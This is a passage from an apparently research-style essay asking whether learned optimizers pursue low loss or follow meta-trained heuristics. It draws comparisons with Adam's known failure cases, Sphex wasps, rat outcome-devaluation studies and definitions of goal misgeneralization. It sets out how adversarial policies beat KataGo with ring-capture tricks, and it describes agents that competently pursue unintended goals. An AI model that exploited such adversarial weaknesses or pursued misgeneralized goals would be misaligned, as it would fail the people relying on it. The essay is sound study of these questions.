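The Adam and AdamW runs used settings tuned at a width of 1,024, so they might have ranked higher if retuned at each width. The VeLO design tested here also received only this brief meta-training, unlike the VeLO that Google released.

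Adam has the same problem with width. Thérien and colleagues measured the signals inside networks during training and found that, in wide networks, the signals grew out of control sooner under ordinary Adam than under the unscaled learned optimizers. The scaling rules kept the signals steady with both kinds of optimizer. Divergence on a wide model is therefore poor evidence that an optimizer has no goal. It results from how layers add up their inputs, so an optimizer that pursued low loss would also diverge unless it had learned to compensate for width.

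The rules also helped in conditions they were not designed for. In runs of 25,000 steps, 25 times the meta-training horizon, both scaled optimizers lowered the loss steadily on all three models tested. The best unscaled optimizer made no progress on one model, became unstable on another and diverged after 8,000 steps on the third. The scaled optimizers also did better on networks with 16 layers, although meta-training had used networks with only three. Thérien and colleagues are unsure why longer runs improved, but suspect it was because the signals between layers stayed steady.

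If failures on wide models, deep models and long runs share a cause, they should not count as three separate pieces of evidence that learned optimizers do not pursue low loss. The μLO repair has limits, however, since it did poorly in the long GPT-2 runs of the PyLO tests.

### More practice with late steps

Another repair changes the optimizer's meta-training but not its design. *Towards Robust Unroll Generalization in Learned Optimizers* (Huang, Thérien and Belilovsky, 2025) introduced a method called LoLO, which saves partly trained target models and starts some later meta-training runs from them. This trains the optimizer on more late steps without extra computation. Because such restarts can make meta-training collapse, LoLO also trains the optimizer to imitate Adam at first.

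The team meta-trained on runs of 1,000 steps and tested on runs of 10,000. On small ImageNet photographs, a ResNet18 classifier reached 36.5% accuracy with the new method, compared with 33.8% after ordinary meta-training and 35.6% with AdamW. A small language model reached a loss of 4.13 with the new method, compared with 4.29 after ordinary meta-training and 4.31 with AdamW. Gradually lengthening the meta-training runs, the more obvious remedy, gave worse results than ordinary meta-training on both models.

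A later version, ELO (July 2026), chooses its restarting points more carefully. After each run, it saves the target model from the step with the lowest loss, because the loss levelled off or rose after that. The next run continues from the saved model with probability 0.8 and otherwise begins with random weights. A chain therefore averages 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 runs, so the optimizer can train on steps well beyond the length of a single run.

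ELO's score changes during meta-training:

score = (1 − α) × imitation error + α × target model's loss

As α rises from 0 to 1, the optimizer goes from copying an expert, either Adam or Muon, to lowering the loss. The imitation error has separate terms for direction and size. Huang and colleagues got the best results with a weight of 0.7 on direction and 0.3 on size, and infer that direction matters more. This is plausible, but the terms have different units, so the weights do not directly measure importance.

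ELO made a dramatic difference to the small network that μLO also builds on. Huang and colleagues used it to train two image classifiers on ImageNet for 50,000 steps:

| Optimizer | Vision transformer, accuracy | ResNet-50, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary meta-training | 32.1% | 65.3% |
| Small network, lengthening runs | 67.7% | 71.9% |
| Small network, ELO | 75.2% | 74.1% |
| Celo2, ordinary meta-training | 75.9% | 75.8% |
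| Celo2, ELO | 76.4% | 76.1% |
| AdamW | 74.0% | 75.8% |

The small network had the same design and inputs in all three versions, so a lack of capacity did not cause the original failure. ELO improved how the network responds to gradients. It cannot have trained the network to use the loss to correct itself, because the loss is not among the network's inputs.

Much of the improvement came from imitating Adam, which stabilized meta-training and greatly improved the optimizer's results on a language model even without the restarts. Adding restarts helped further, and the benefit grew later in the run, as one would expect if late failures came from too little training on that stage. At the start of meta-training, though, the score depended on how closely the optimizer copied Adam and not on the loss, so the optimizer became more reliable partly by becoming more like a fixed formula.

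The accuracies above are for photographs that the classifiers did not train on, so they are only indirect evidence about training loss. Huang and colleagues found that learned optimizers overfitted when used with the image distortions that suited AdamW, and needed stronger distortions. ELO did not remove every weakness. Muon beat the ELO version of Celo2 on a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers handle changes in model size less well than strong hand-designed optimizers do.

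### Reinforcement learning

Despite VeLO's failures in reinforcement learning, a learned optimizer can handle such tasks without having been trained on them, at least when the controllers are small. Moudgil and colleagues used PPO to train networks with two hidden layers of 64 units on the Atari games Asterix, Freeway and Space Invaders. Celo2 matched AdamW, although it had not been trained on any reinforcement learning tasks.

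The comparison with VeLO was uneven, because the researchers tried several step sizes for Celo2 and AdamW, while VeLO set its own. VeLO may also have taken smaller steps at the wrong time, because PPO's loss can rise as the controller improves. Celo2 does not receive the loss, so it cannot respond to it in this way. Researchers could test this explanation by giving VeLO a constant loss signal on the same games. If its scores improved, its failure would have come from responding to the loss rather than ignoring it.

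Lan and colleagues (2023) found in *Learning to Optimize for Reinforcement Learning* that learned optimizers built for ordinary training did badly even on simple reinforcement learning tasks. They attributed this to noisy gradients whose distribution changes as the agent learns. To address it, they meta-trained an optimizer on several agents at different stages of learning, so that it always received a mixture of early and late gradients, and built more of Adam's structure into the update rule. The resulting optimizer was meta-trained only on toy tasks but also worked on simulated robots.

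*Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?* (Goldie et al., 2024) introduces OPEN, an optimizer that receives information about problems specific to reinforcement learning, such as units that have stopped responding, and can add random noise to its updates to encourage exploration. OPEN equalled or beat standard optimizers on the tasks it was trained on and transferred to some new ones. Its meta-training rewarded the agent's final score in the task rather than a low PPO loss. If OPEN pursues anything, it is more plausibly a high score than a low loss, so a rising loss would not count as a failure.

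*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie et al., 2025) compares several ways of finding learning rules, including training a neural network, condensing a trained network into a formula and having a language model write code. Formulas and code are easier to inspect than a network. If a short formula reproduced everything a trained optimizer did, we would have little reason to think that the network contained a separate process directed at low loss.

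### From 160 steps to 250,000

The largest jump in run length comes from *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (October 2026). Its optimizer stores averages of past gradients over separate stretches of time: the latest step, the two steps before it, the four before those, and so on. A network with about 37,000 parameters then decides how to mix them for each group of up to 256 weights:

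update = −s × (a₁S₁ + a₂S₂ + …)

Each S is a stored average. The shares a₁, a₂ and so on are nonnegative and add up to 1, and the scale s lies between 0 and 2. The optimizer can therefore only step against a weighted average of past gradients. Celo2 restricts the size of an update, whereas this design mainly restricts its direction.

The researchers meta-trained the optimizer on four networks with fewer than 9,000 parameters each, in runs of 160 steps. They then ran it for 250,000 steps on two small language models, three times each. When it updated all the weights, its average validation loss on BERT-Tiny was 3.54, compared with 3.74 for Adam, although its loss was lower in only two of the three runs. On GPT-Tiny, Adam did slightly better, with a loss of 4.19 compared with 4.20.

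In a test on a larger model, BERT-Base, the learned optimizer matched Adam exactly after 100,000 steps when Adam handled some of the layers. The match is not very impressive, because BERT-Base had apparently learned little with either optimizer. Both runs finished with a loss of 7.41, about twice the loss of the much smaller BERT-Tiny.

An optimizer trained on 160 steps may have worked for 250,000 partly because it hardly needed a long memory. When the researchers limited its history to the latest 63 steps, the results barely changed, even in a run of 100,000 steps. With such a short memory and no step counter, the optimizer cannot directly distinguish step 1,000 from step 90,000, so a long run is unfamiliar only if the gradients and weights become unfamiliar. VeLO also receives the run's planned length and its progress so far. These inputs carry more information about the goal of a low final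 loss, but they can also be unfamiliar in a new run.

The restriction on direction cannot explain all of this stability. In a test on a vision transformer, the researchers fixed s at 1 and compared the learned shares with equal shares. All three runs with learned shares finished, and all three with equal shares diverged. Meta-training must therefore have taught the network a response to gradients and weights that helps stability, since the network does not receive the loss as an input.

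### Celo2 without tuning

The same paper compared several learned optimizers on 12 tasks without tuning them for each task. VeLO did well and Celo2 did badly, the reverse of the results in the Celo2 paper.

| Optimizer | Average over 12 tasks, relative to Adam with fixed settings | Vision transformer, accuracy | BERT-Tiny, loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-history optimizer | +5.3% | 31.2% | 3.46 |
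| VeLO | +4.5% | 35.2% | 3.85 |
| μLO | +0.4% | 20.5% | 3.81 |
| Celo2 | −6.0% | 15.9% | 5.16 |
| Adam, fixed settings | 0 | 25.4% | 3.78 |

The gradient-history optimizer's average and its BERT-Tiny result come from a version that used Adam to update some layers. The averages combine validation loss on two language models with test accuracy on the other tasks, so they do not measure training loss.

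Celo2's deficit comes entirely from two tasks, BERT-Tiny and the vision transformer. Without them, its average would be about 0.4% above Adam's. The vision transformer also accounts for more than half of VeLO's lead, which would fall to about 1.8% without it. The contradiction is therefore smaller than it appears from the averages.

The step size probably explains much of what remains. In their own tests, Moudgil and colleagues tried seven step sizes for each task, increased the step size gradually at the start and reduced it later. For their vision transformer, the best peak value was 0.000046. In the comparison, Celo2 trained a different vision transformer with a constant step size of 0.001, more than 20 times larger. It trained the language models with a schedule, but with a step size that Moudgil and colleagues had chosen for another model. The target models were also much smaller than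 those in Celo2's own large tests. Only a new sweep of step sizes could show how much each difference contributed.

Adam depended less on tuning. When the researchers tuned it for each of the 12 tasks, its average rose by only 2.9%. VeLO chose its own step sizes and still beat Adam with fixed settings, so its learned control of step size is useful, even though it breaks down on some larger models and longer runs. Celo2 avoids this breakdown by having the user set the step size.

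### Who responds to the loss

A researcher who trains a model with seven step sizes and keeps the best result is pursuing low loss. Celo2's successes depended on this search. The best step size fell by a factor of 23, from 0.000464 for the language model with 30 million parameters to 0.00002 for the one with 1.3 billion. Moudgil and colleagues also report that Celo2 becomes unstable when the step size is too large.

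Celo2 could not have made this correction itself. It does not receive the loss as an input, and normalization prevents it from shrinking its steps. If its network halved every output for a tensor, RMS(Δ) would halve too, and the update would stay the same. In this respect, Celo2 is less able to pursue low loss than VeLO, yet it avoids several of VeLO's failures.

A guard can monitor the loss automatically, so the user doesn't have to. *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers* (Prémont-Schwarz, Vitků and Feyereisl, 2022) pairs a learned optimizer with a hand-designed one. The guard compares the losses the two are expected to reach and continues with the better optimizer. This addresses a common pattern in which the learned optimizer starts quickly and then stalls while the hand-designed one keeps improving. The combination is also guaranteed to converge under certain mathematical assumptions.

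The guarded system meets a modest standard for goal pursuit, because what it does depends on which option leads to a lower loss. But a few lines of ordinary code make that comparison, and the learned optimizer inside is unchanged. The system's success shows that people can easily add a check on the loss from outside, but it doesn't show that the learned optimizer ever had one.

These repairs weaken the argument that the failures show learned optimizers do not pursue low loss. Researchers removed or reduced failures by rescaling updates, widening meta-training and adding practice with late steps. None of these changes required giving the optimizer the loss or making it check whether its updates were working. Many of the failures therefore came from particular designs, and an optimizer without a goal could avoid them.

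However, the success of these repairs is not evidence that the optimizers pursue low loss. Better-scaled updates and broader practice would help both an optimizer that pursues low loss with limited ability and one that follows a heuristic shaped by meta-training. If both were equally likely to stay stable after the repair, success would not favor either explanation. For the optimizers that receive no loss, a simpler explanation is that meta-training found a response to gradients that works on a wider range of models.

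## How other systems fail in unfamiliar conditions

The earlier calculations for VeLO relied on guesses about how often heuristics and limited pursuers of low loss would fail. Systems that people understand better can help check those guesses. Adam is a fixed formula, Go programs search for winning moves, and rats can press a lever either out of habit or to get food.

### A problem on which Adam goes the wrong way

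Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, give a very simple problem that defeats Adam. It has a single weight, x, which must stay between −1 and 1. The loss at each step is a straight line, and the lines repeat in threes:

3x, −x, −x, 3x, −x, −x, …

Each group of three losses adds up to x, so the best value for the weight is −1 and the worst is +1. Any slope above 2 can replace the slope of 3.

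SGD has no trouble here. In each round it moves the weight by −3 + 1 + 1 = −1 step sizes, so the weight soon arrives at −1 and stays near it if the steps shrink over time. Adam, here without momentum, first divides each slope by the square root of v, a running average of squared slopes:

new v = β × old v + (1 − β) × slope²

For a steepest slope of 3, Reddi and colleagues set β to 0.1. After a few rounds, v settles into a repeating pattern:

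| Slope | v | Adam's move, in step sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.21 | −1.05 |
| −1 | 1.72 | +0.76 |
| −1 | 1.07 | +0.97 |

The moves add up to +0.68, so Adam moves the weight to +1, the worst point available. The steep slope raises v as soon as it arrives, which cuts its own effect by almost two thirds. Little of that increase remains in v when the shallow slopes arrive.

A β of 0.1 is far from the usual 0.999, but other settings do not remove the problem. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) proves that for every fixed setting of Adam's two running averages, some sequence of this kind sends the weight to the wrong end. The result also covers AdamW, NAdam and Muon. But the effect can be tiny. With the common settings of 0.9 and 0.999, the paper's formulas imply that this three-step pattern sends the weight to the wrong end only if the steep slope lies between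 2 and about 2.00005. Being at the wrong end then adds less than 0.00004 to the average loss per step.

Reddi and colleagues' remedy, AMSGrad, divides by the square root of the largest v so far. In the example, that maximum stays at 8.21, and the weight moves by −0.35 step sizes a round, in the right direction. But *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) shows that on some simple problems AMSGrad can settle at a point where the loss is higher than anywhere nearby.

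If failure counts against goal pursuit in VeLO, it counts equally in Adam. A defender of the argument from failure can accept this, since hardly anyone thinks Adam has a goal. But the argument would give the wrong answer about SGD, which succeeds on the same problem and has no more of a goal than Adam does. An opponent can add that the short memory of v completely explains Adam's failure, so saying that Adam has no goal adds nothing to the explanation. Adam's case supports the guess that a heuristic is very likely to fail in conditions that don't suit it, but it gives no information about how likely a pursuer is to fail.

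Like learned optimizers, hand-designed ones can also be tuned in ways that transfer badly to new tasks. In *Practical Tradeoffs Between Memory, Compute, and Performance in Learned Optimizers*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2022) searched for good settings of NAdamW on a small network that classifies pictures of clothing, then used the best settings on four other tasks. As they tried more settings, NAdamW kept improving on the clothing pictures, and it also improved on two of the other tasks, a convolutional image classifier and a language model. On the other two, an ImageNet classifier and an autoencoder, the settings showed signs of fitting the clothing task too closely.

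Something similar happened to a learned optimizer in the same study. Early in meta-training on the clothing task, it beat the hand-designed optimizers on that task and on the convolutional classifier, which it had not trained on. With more meta-training, it kept improving on the clothing task but got worse on the classifier. NAdamW's formula was the same with its early and later settings, so its decline doesn't mean that it stopped pursuing low loss. The learned optimizer's decline can also be explained without supposing that it lost a goal. In both cases, a search for good results on one task found settings or parameters that suited that task too closely.

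### Go programs that search for a win

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and capture the opponent's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human, uses a neural network with two main outputs. One suggests moves, and the other, the value output, estimates the chance of winning from a position. KataGo uses both to search through many continuations and chooses a move that leads to good ones. It therefore fits Hubinger and colleagues' search-based definition of an optimizer much better than Celo2 does.

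Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to beat it. This adversary played game after game against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It ended up with a strange strategy that loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo nearly every time:

| Positions KataGo examines per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
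| No look-ahead | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. The win rates for 1 million and 10 million positions per move come from only 50 games each.

The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. A Go expert on the research team learned this strategy from records of the adversary's games and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert could also win after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

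KataGo loses these games because its network misjudges rings. For most of a losing game, the network estimates KataGo's chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The researchers also compared the network's internal signals on two boards that differed by a single stone, which either completed the ring or broke it. The signals stayed similar through the earlier layers and then differed sharply in a few channels of one layer. Looking further ahead helps, probably because the search sometimes reaches the capture. When it doesn't, KataGo still depends on the network's mistaken estimate.

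Defending against the trick turned out to be hard. KataGo's developer began starting some practice games from ring positions, and the resulting networks learned to beat the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against those networks and against two defences of their own:

| Defence | New adversary's method | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
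|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, 2023 network | Gets KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from ring positions, 2024 network | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A long ring, learned from an early starting point | 512 | 81% |
| A vision transformer instead of a convolutional network | A ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

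The defences made attacks harder. The adversary with the long ring, for example, won only 4% of its games when the program examined 4,096 positions per move. But the vision transformer's losses show that convolutional networks did not cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues think a likely cause is that these programs learn by playing against themselves and may therefore rarely explore such positions.

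The last section began from the idea that a failure caused by a missing goal should survive repairs that do not supply the goal. But a failure that survives such repairs is not necessarily caused by a missing goal. KataGo's weakness survived several repairs even though KataGo searches for winning moves. The two-stone trick also shows that a system with a goal can fail to use relevant information. The trick relies on a rule against repeating earlier positions, which stops KataGo from recapturing. KataGo trained under that rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids. Similarly, VeLO receives information about the loss but does not respond correctly when it diverges.

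A program that tries to win but cannot calculate every game to the end has to estimate which positions are good, and its estimates can be wrong in positions unlike those it has practised. KataGo's value output can fairly be called a shaped heuristic, but the failure of that heuristic in these games is compatible with KataGo trying to win. If VeLO pursued low loss, it would have to rely on similar estimates of what its updates will do, so it could fail in the same way.

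Another reply is that KataGo pursues a high estimated chance of winning rather than a win. On that reading, it achieves its goal for most of the game, and losing the game shows that the goal was wrong. It is easier to judge whether a bad estimate is part of a system's goal or its model of the world when the system represents the two separately.

### The right goal and a wrong picture of the world

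*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a planner with two separate learned parts. A transition model predicts the state that will follow each action, and a reward model scores the predicted states. The planner picks the actions with the best predicted score. A better transition model would probably help if the planner fails because its transition model is wrong, but it could make matters worse if the reward model is biased, because the planner would pursue the wrong outcome more competently.

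A planner of this kind could pursue the right goal and still diverge as an optimizer. Suppose again that there is a single weight on a bowl-shaped loss, and that the planner uses its transition model to predict the loss for every step size, then picks the one with the lowest predicted loss. The curvature in its model is 1, so it picks a step size of 1, which should take the weight straight to the bottom. But the real curvature is 2.1, so each step multiplies the weight by −1.1 and the loss grows without limit.

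SGD with a fixed step size of 1 would produce exactly the same sequence of weights, so an experimenter could not tell it from the planner by looking at the loss curve, or even at a record of every step. To tell them apart, the experimenter would have to change something. Correcting the curvature in the planner's transition model would lead it to choose a step size of about 0.48, which takes the weight to the minimum in one step. SGD has no such model to correct. If the planner's reward model favoured a weight of 1 over a weight of 0, the same correction would lead the planner to move the weight reliably to 1, where the loss is higher than at the minimum.

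The planner could also correct the error itself if it could learn during the run. It would need only one step, because a weight that goes from 1 to −1.1 at a step size of 1 shows that the curvature is 2.1. So a pursuer that can update its beliefs should recover quickly in this example, while one that can't would diverge for as long as SGD does.

Real planning agents make comparable mistakes. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that plan by generating target states and trying to reach them. Some of these targets are impossible to reach, either permanently or from the agent's current state. Zhao found that most of these agents accepted such targets without checking them and pursued them, often erratically. Adding a component that estimates whether a target is feasible, so that the agent can reject impossible ones, significantly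 improved several kinds of planning agent.

Zhao's agents keep heading for places they cannot reach because they pursue a target without checking whether it makes sense. This may look like a machine stuck in a routine, but the agents were already pursuing targets before the repair. The repair improved which targets they chose.

### The wasp at the burrow

Philosophers and cognitive scientists often cite digger wasps of the genus *Sphex* as an example of a routine that only looks purposeful. A female paralyses a cricket as food for her young and drags it to the entrance of her burrow. She goes in as if to check that all is well, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is below, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. In the popular version of the story, an experimenter moved the cricket forty times, and the wasp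 never pulled it straight in. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mindless repetition, and Daniel Dennett used the story for about thirty years.

*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the story to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published the experiment in 1879. Fabre did report forty repetitions by one wasp, but he also found that wasps in another colony of the same species gave up the routine after a few trials and took their crickets straight in. The story reached cognitive science through a 1963 book by the engineer Dean Wooldridge. His likely source described Fabre's forty trials and, in the same paragraph, an American wasp that broke the routine, but Wooldridge left out the American wasp.

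Later tests also gave mixed results. In one caterpillar-hunting species, wasps repeated the routine up to twenty times before breaking out of it, while in another they stopped after three or four. The most systematic test was Jane Brockmann's in 1985, which moved the prey of 31 wasps to fifteen different positions:

| Response | Wasps |
|---|---|
| Repeated the visit all fifteen times | 12 |
| Broke the routine and took the prey straight in | 10 |
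| Gave up searching for the prey | 5 |
| Did not finish for other reasons | 4 |

Even for the wasps that persisted, repeating the visit may normally be useful. Some wasps turn around inside the burrow because they have to face the right way to drag the prey in. Brockmann thought the repeated entries were almost certainly an adaptation to prey that can get stuck in the burrow. The repetition may be wasteful only because a human keeps moving the cricket.

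A recent experiment suggests that the wasp can also get information from the visit. Oi, Moreno-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp*, studied a digger wasp that feeds larvae in several burrows over many days. When the researchers offered a caterpillar just before a wasp inspected a burrow, 22 of 25 wasps refused it. When they offered one just after the inspection, often less than a minute later, 21 of 25 took it.

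Oi and colleagues conclude that the wasps' decisions depend on what they learn inside. But the figures alone would also fit a fixed sequence in which any inspection switches the wasp to accepting food, regardless of what it finds. To rule that out, an experimenter has to change what the wasp finds. According to Keijzer, the Dutch biologist Gerard Baerends had done this by 1941, using artificial nests in which he could add or remove caterpillars. The wasps varied how much food they brought depending on the state of the larva and the number of caterpillars left, and the effect of one inspection could last into the next day.

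People who judge wasps by Fabre's forty trials mistake one striking failure for the normal case. Readers of reports on learned optimizers can make the same mistake. A famous divergence may come from one run of one trained copy, and Harrison and colleagues' copies of a single design varied greatly.

### Food that a rat no longer wants

Psychologists have a better way to tell a habit from an action aimed at a result. They change how much the result is worth and leave everything else alone. Adams and Dickinson did this with rats in *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), and the method became known as outcome devaluation. It has three stages:

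1. A rat learns to press a lever for one kind of food. It also gets another kind without pressing.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenters let the rat eat one of the foods and then make it ill with an injection, so that it comes to avoid that food.
3. The rat returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything.

In the last stage, rats that had learned to avoid the food from the lever pressed it less than rats that had learned to avoid the free food. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone cannot explain the difference. Pressing the lever produced nothing at this stage, so the rats could not have learned then that it led to something unpleasant. They had to combine what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food.

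Adams (1982) then varied the amount of training. Rats that had earned 100 pellets before the food became aversive pressed less in the test. Rats that had earned 500 went on pressing about as much as rats that still liked the food.

The overtrained rats' failure is much stronger evidence of a missing goal than VeLO's divergence is. The rats could see the lever, press it and stop pressing it, and they had learned to avoid the food in the same way as the other rats. This makes inability a much less likely explanation for the failure, which raises the likelihood ratio in favour of a habit in the earlier calculation. Inability is still possible, because long training might have made it harder for the rats to recall the food at the lever. But a critic who argues this has to name a specific ability and can then look for it.

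Outcome devaluation also shows that success in familiar conditions reveals little about goals. Before the food became aversive, both groups pressed the lever and ate what they earned. Longer training can even make the behaviour less dependent on its result, at least in this experiment. VeLO's meta-training was very long and always rewarded a low final loss, so it never had to produce an optimizer that would behave differently if a low loss stopped being worth having.

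### Telling the failures apart

The severity of a failure does not help to distinguish systems that pursue a goal from those that follow heuristics. Adam moves its weight to the worst point available, and KataGo loses games to an opponent that amateurs can beat. Whether a system repeats a failure is not much more informative, because that depends on whether it can learn from its mistakes. KataGo's frozen network loses to the ring in game after game, while many wasps change their behaviour within a few trials. VeLO's parameters are also fixed while it trains a target model, so we should expect it to repeat its mistakes from one run to the next, whether or not it has a goal.

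Recovery is more informative, but only if it happens while the cause of the trouble is still present. If the steep slopes started to come more often, Adam would reverse and move toward −1, but that would show only that its formula suits the new slopes. VeLO's recovery was of this kind, since its results improved when the planned length returned to its usual range. The wasps that pulled their prey straight in, however, did so while the experimenter was still interfering. Their behavior is suggestive but not conclusive, because it might come from a simple rule, such as skipping a step after enough repetitions.

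The rat experiments are a stricter test, because training had never rewarded the correct response. VeLO came closest to passing such a test when it responded to a worsening validation loss by taking smaller steps, but meta-training may already have rewarded that response. The fault imagined at the start, which reverses every update, would be closer to outcome devaluation, because ordinary meta-training does not reward an optimizer for reversing its outputs.

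Trying other means is even harder to explain as a fixed routine. Keijzer describes a wasp on a steep slope whose caterpillar kept sliding away when she let go of it to turn round. After six failures she gripped it by the middle, hauled it above the entrance and held it with her legs while she turned. *The effects of social and foraging experiences across cognitive domains* tests paper wasps for this flexibility using a box with doors that they must push, pull or slide to escape. Once a wasp has used one type of door three times, the experimenters tape that door shut.

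An optimizer has fewer alternatives, but VeLO can change both the size and the direction of its updates. Suppose that on a failing run VeLO's steps shrank but kept the same direction while the loss rose for thousands of steps. That would be stronger evidence against the pursuit of low loss than the divergence itself, because VeLO would have had enough time to try changing direction.

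## Measures that try to separate a missing goal from a missing ability

Several research groups have tried to measure whether a system failed because it was pursuing a different goal or because it lacked the ability to succeed. They designed their measures for game-playing agents and language models, but most are general enough to apply to a learned optimizer too.

### Competent and incompetent failures

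In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. In a capability failure, by contrast, the system stops doing anything sensible.

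The researchers could also distinguish between two similar wrong goals, reaching the wall at the end of the level and simply moving right. They made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right.

To define goal misgeneralization formally, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions that a system produces. Either the system is an agent that pursues some reward function R, or it is a device that follows a fixed rule d:

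p_agent(τ) = sum over all R of P(τ given R) × prior probability of R

p_device(τ) = sum over all d of P(τ given d) × prior probability of d

A system shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new conditions and p_agent is, on average, higher than p_device. The team tried this out on a small grid, where each possible goal was to reach one particular square:

| Behaviour on the grid | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability of being an agent |
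|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in familiar conditions | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck when the starting point moves | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal from any starting point | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Lower numbers in the middle columns mean a better explanation. Langosco and colleagues count the low probability for the stuck policy as a correct result. It was correct in their setup, because this policy represented one that had memorized a single route and acted at random everywhere else. But a system that was trying to reach the goal with a badly mistaken map of the grid might also get stuck. The test doesn't account for such a system, because p_agent sums over different goals but not over different mistakes about the grid. It assumes that a system with a goal would act competently in new conditions. That is premise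 1 of the argument from failure, so using the test to defend that premise would be circular.

With an optimizer, the result also depends on how one describes the run. When SGD overshoots, as in the earlier single-weight example, every update points towards the bottom of the bowl but raises the loss. Suppose that an agent pursuing low loss gets each step right with probability 0.95, and that the only device on the list acts at random and gets half its steps right. After ten steps, the comparison comes out like this:

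| What counts as a right step | P given agent | P given random device | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| It points towards the bottom | 0.60 | 0.001 | Agent, by about 600 to 1 |
| It lowers the loss | 10⁻¹³ | 0.001 | Device, by 10 billion to 1 |

The result also depends on which devices are on the list. If SGD were included, it would predict all ten steps perfectly, and the top row would no longer give much reason to call the system an agent.

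The list of goals also affects the result. When VeLO trained language models, their weights kept growing. VeLO may look like a skilled pursuer of large weights if the list includes "make the weights large", and like a device if it doesn't. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define.

### Capable of the intended goal

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter definition, which also requires the system to be capable of the intended goal in the new conditions. A system is capable of a task if it can be tuned to do the task well with much less training than learning it from scratch would take. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does well at that goal without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system is capable of the intended goal but does well at some other goal instead. The system need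 not represent that other goal internally.

One of their agents had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that used a wrong order, the agent followed it anyway and collected more and more negative reward. The agent received its past reward as an input, so it had the information it needed to stop following the partner. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, and they class this as a capability failure.

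Another example is closer to learned optimizers because it involves the length of a run. Shah and colleagues trained an agent that earned reward for collecting apples, lost reward when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. The training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always around. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

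An optimizer could plausibly fail in the same way as the agent with the shields. Wu and colleagues showed that meta-training on short runs favours step sizes that are far too small for long ones. An optimizer that keeps taking such small steps for 10,000 iterations may be very good at keeping loss low over the next hundred. If it pursues anything, it pursues low loss soon rather than at the end. That would be goal misgeneralization, and the optimizer would look slow rather than broken.

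Divergence, the case that people disagree about, is harder to classify. A penalty on large weights stabilized VeLO on one language model. If adding that penalty counts as a little tuning, VeLO was capable of the intended goal there, so the divergence was not a capability failure. But a diverging run does not do well at any other recognizable goal, so it is not goal misgeneralization either, and the definition leaves it unclassified.

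Tuning also changes the system. When a person finds a better step size by comparing losses, they may be adding something the optimizer lacked, and success after tuning does not show whether that was an ability or a concern for the loss. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional and hope later work will improve on it.

### Scoring a system against its own abilities

Someone who does their best at a task that is too hard for them fails, but not for want of trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, allow for this by comparing what a system achieves with the most it could have achieved with the abilities it has:

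goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance with the same abilities − random performance)

Each term is an expected value, and random performance is that of a policy that picks actions at random. A score of 1 means that the system made full use of its abilities, so a weak system can fail a task and still be fully goal-directed. A score of 0 means that the system did no better than chance, and a negative score means that it did worse. A score above 1 would mean that the researchers had misjudged its abilities.

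The team tested eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, all now several generations old. The models stacked simulated blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. To measure a model's ability, the researchers first asked it only to estimate the height of one block. They then used its errors to simulate 10,000 attempts at the tower and calculate the height the model should have reached.

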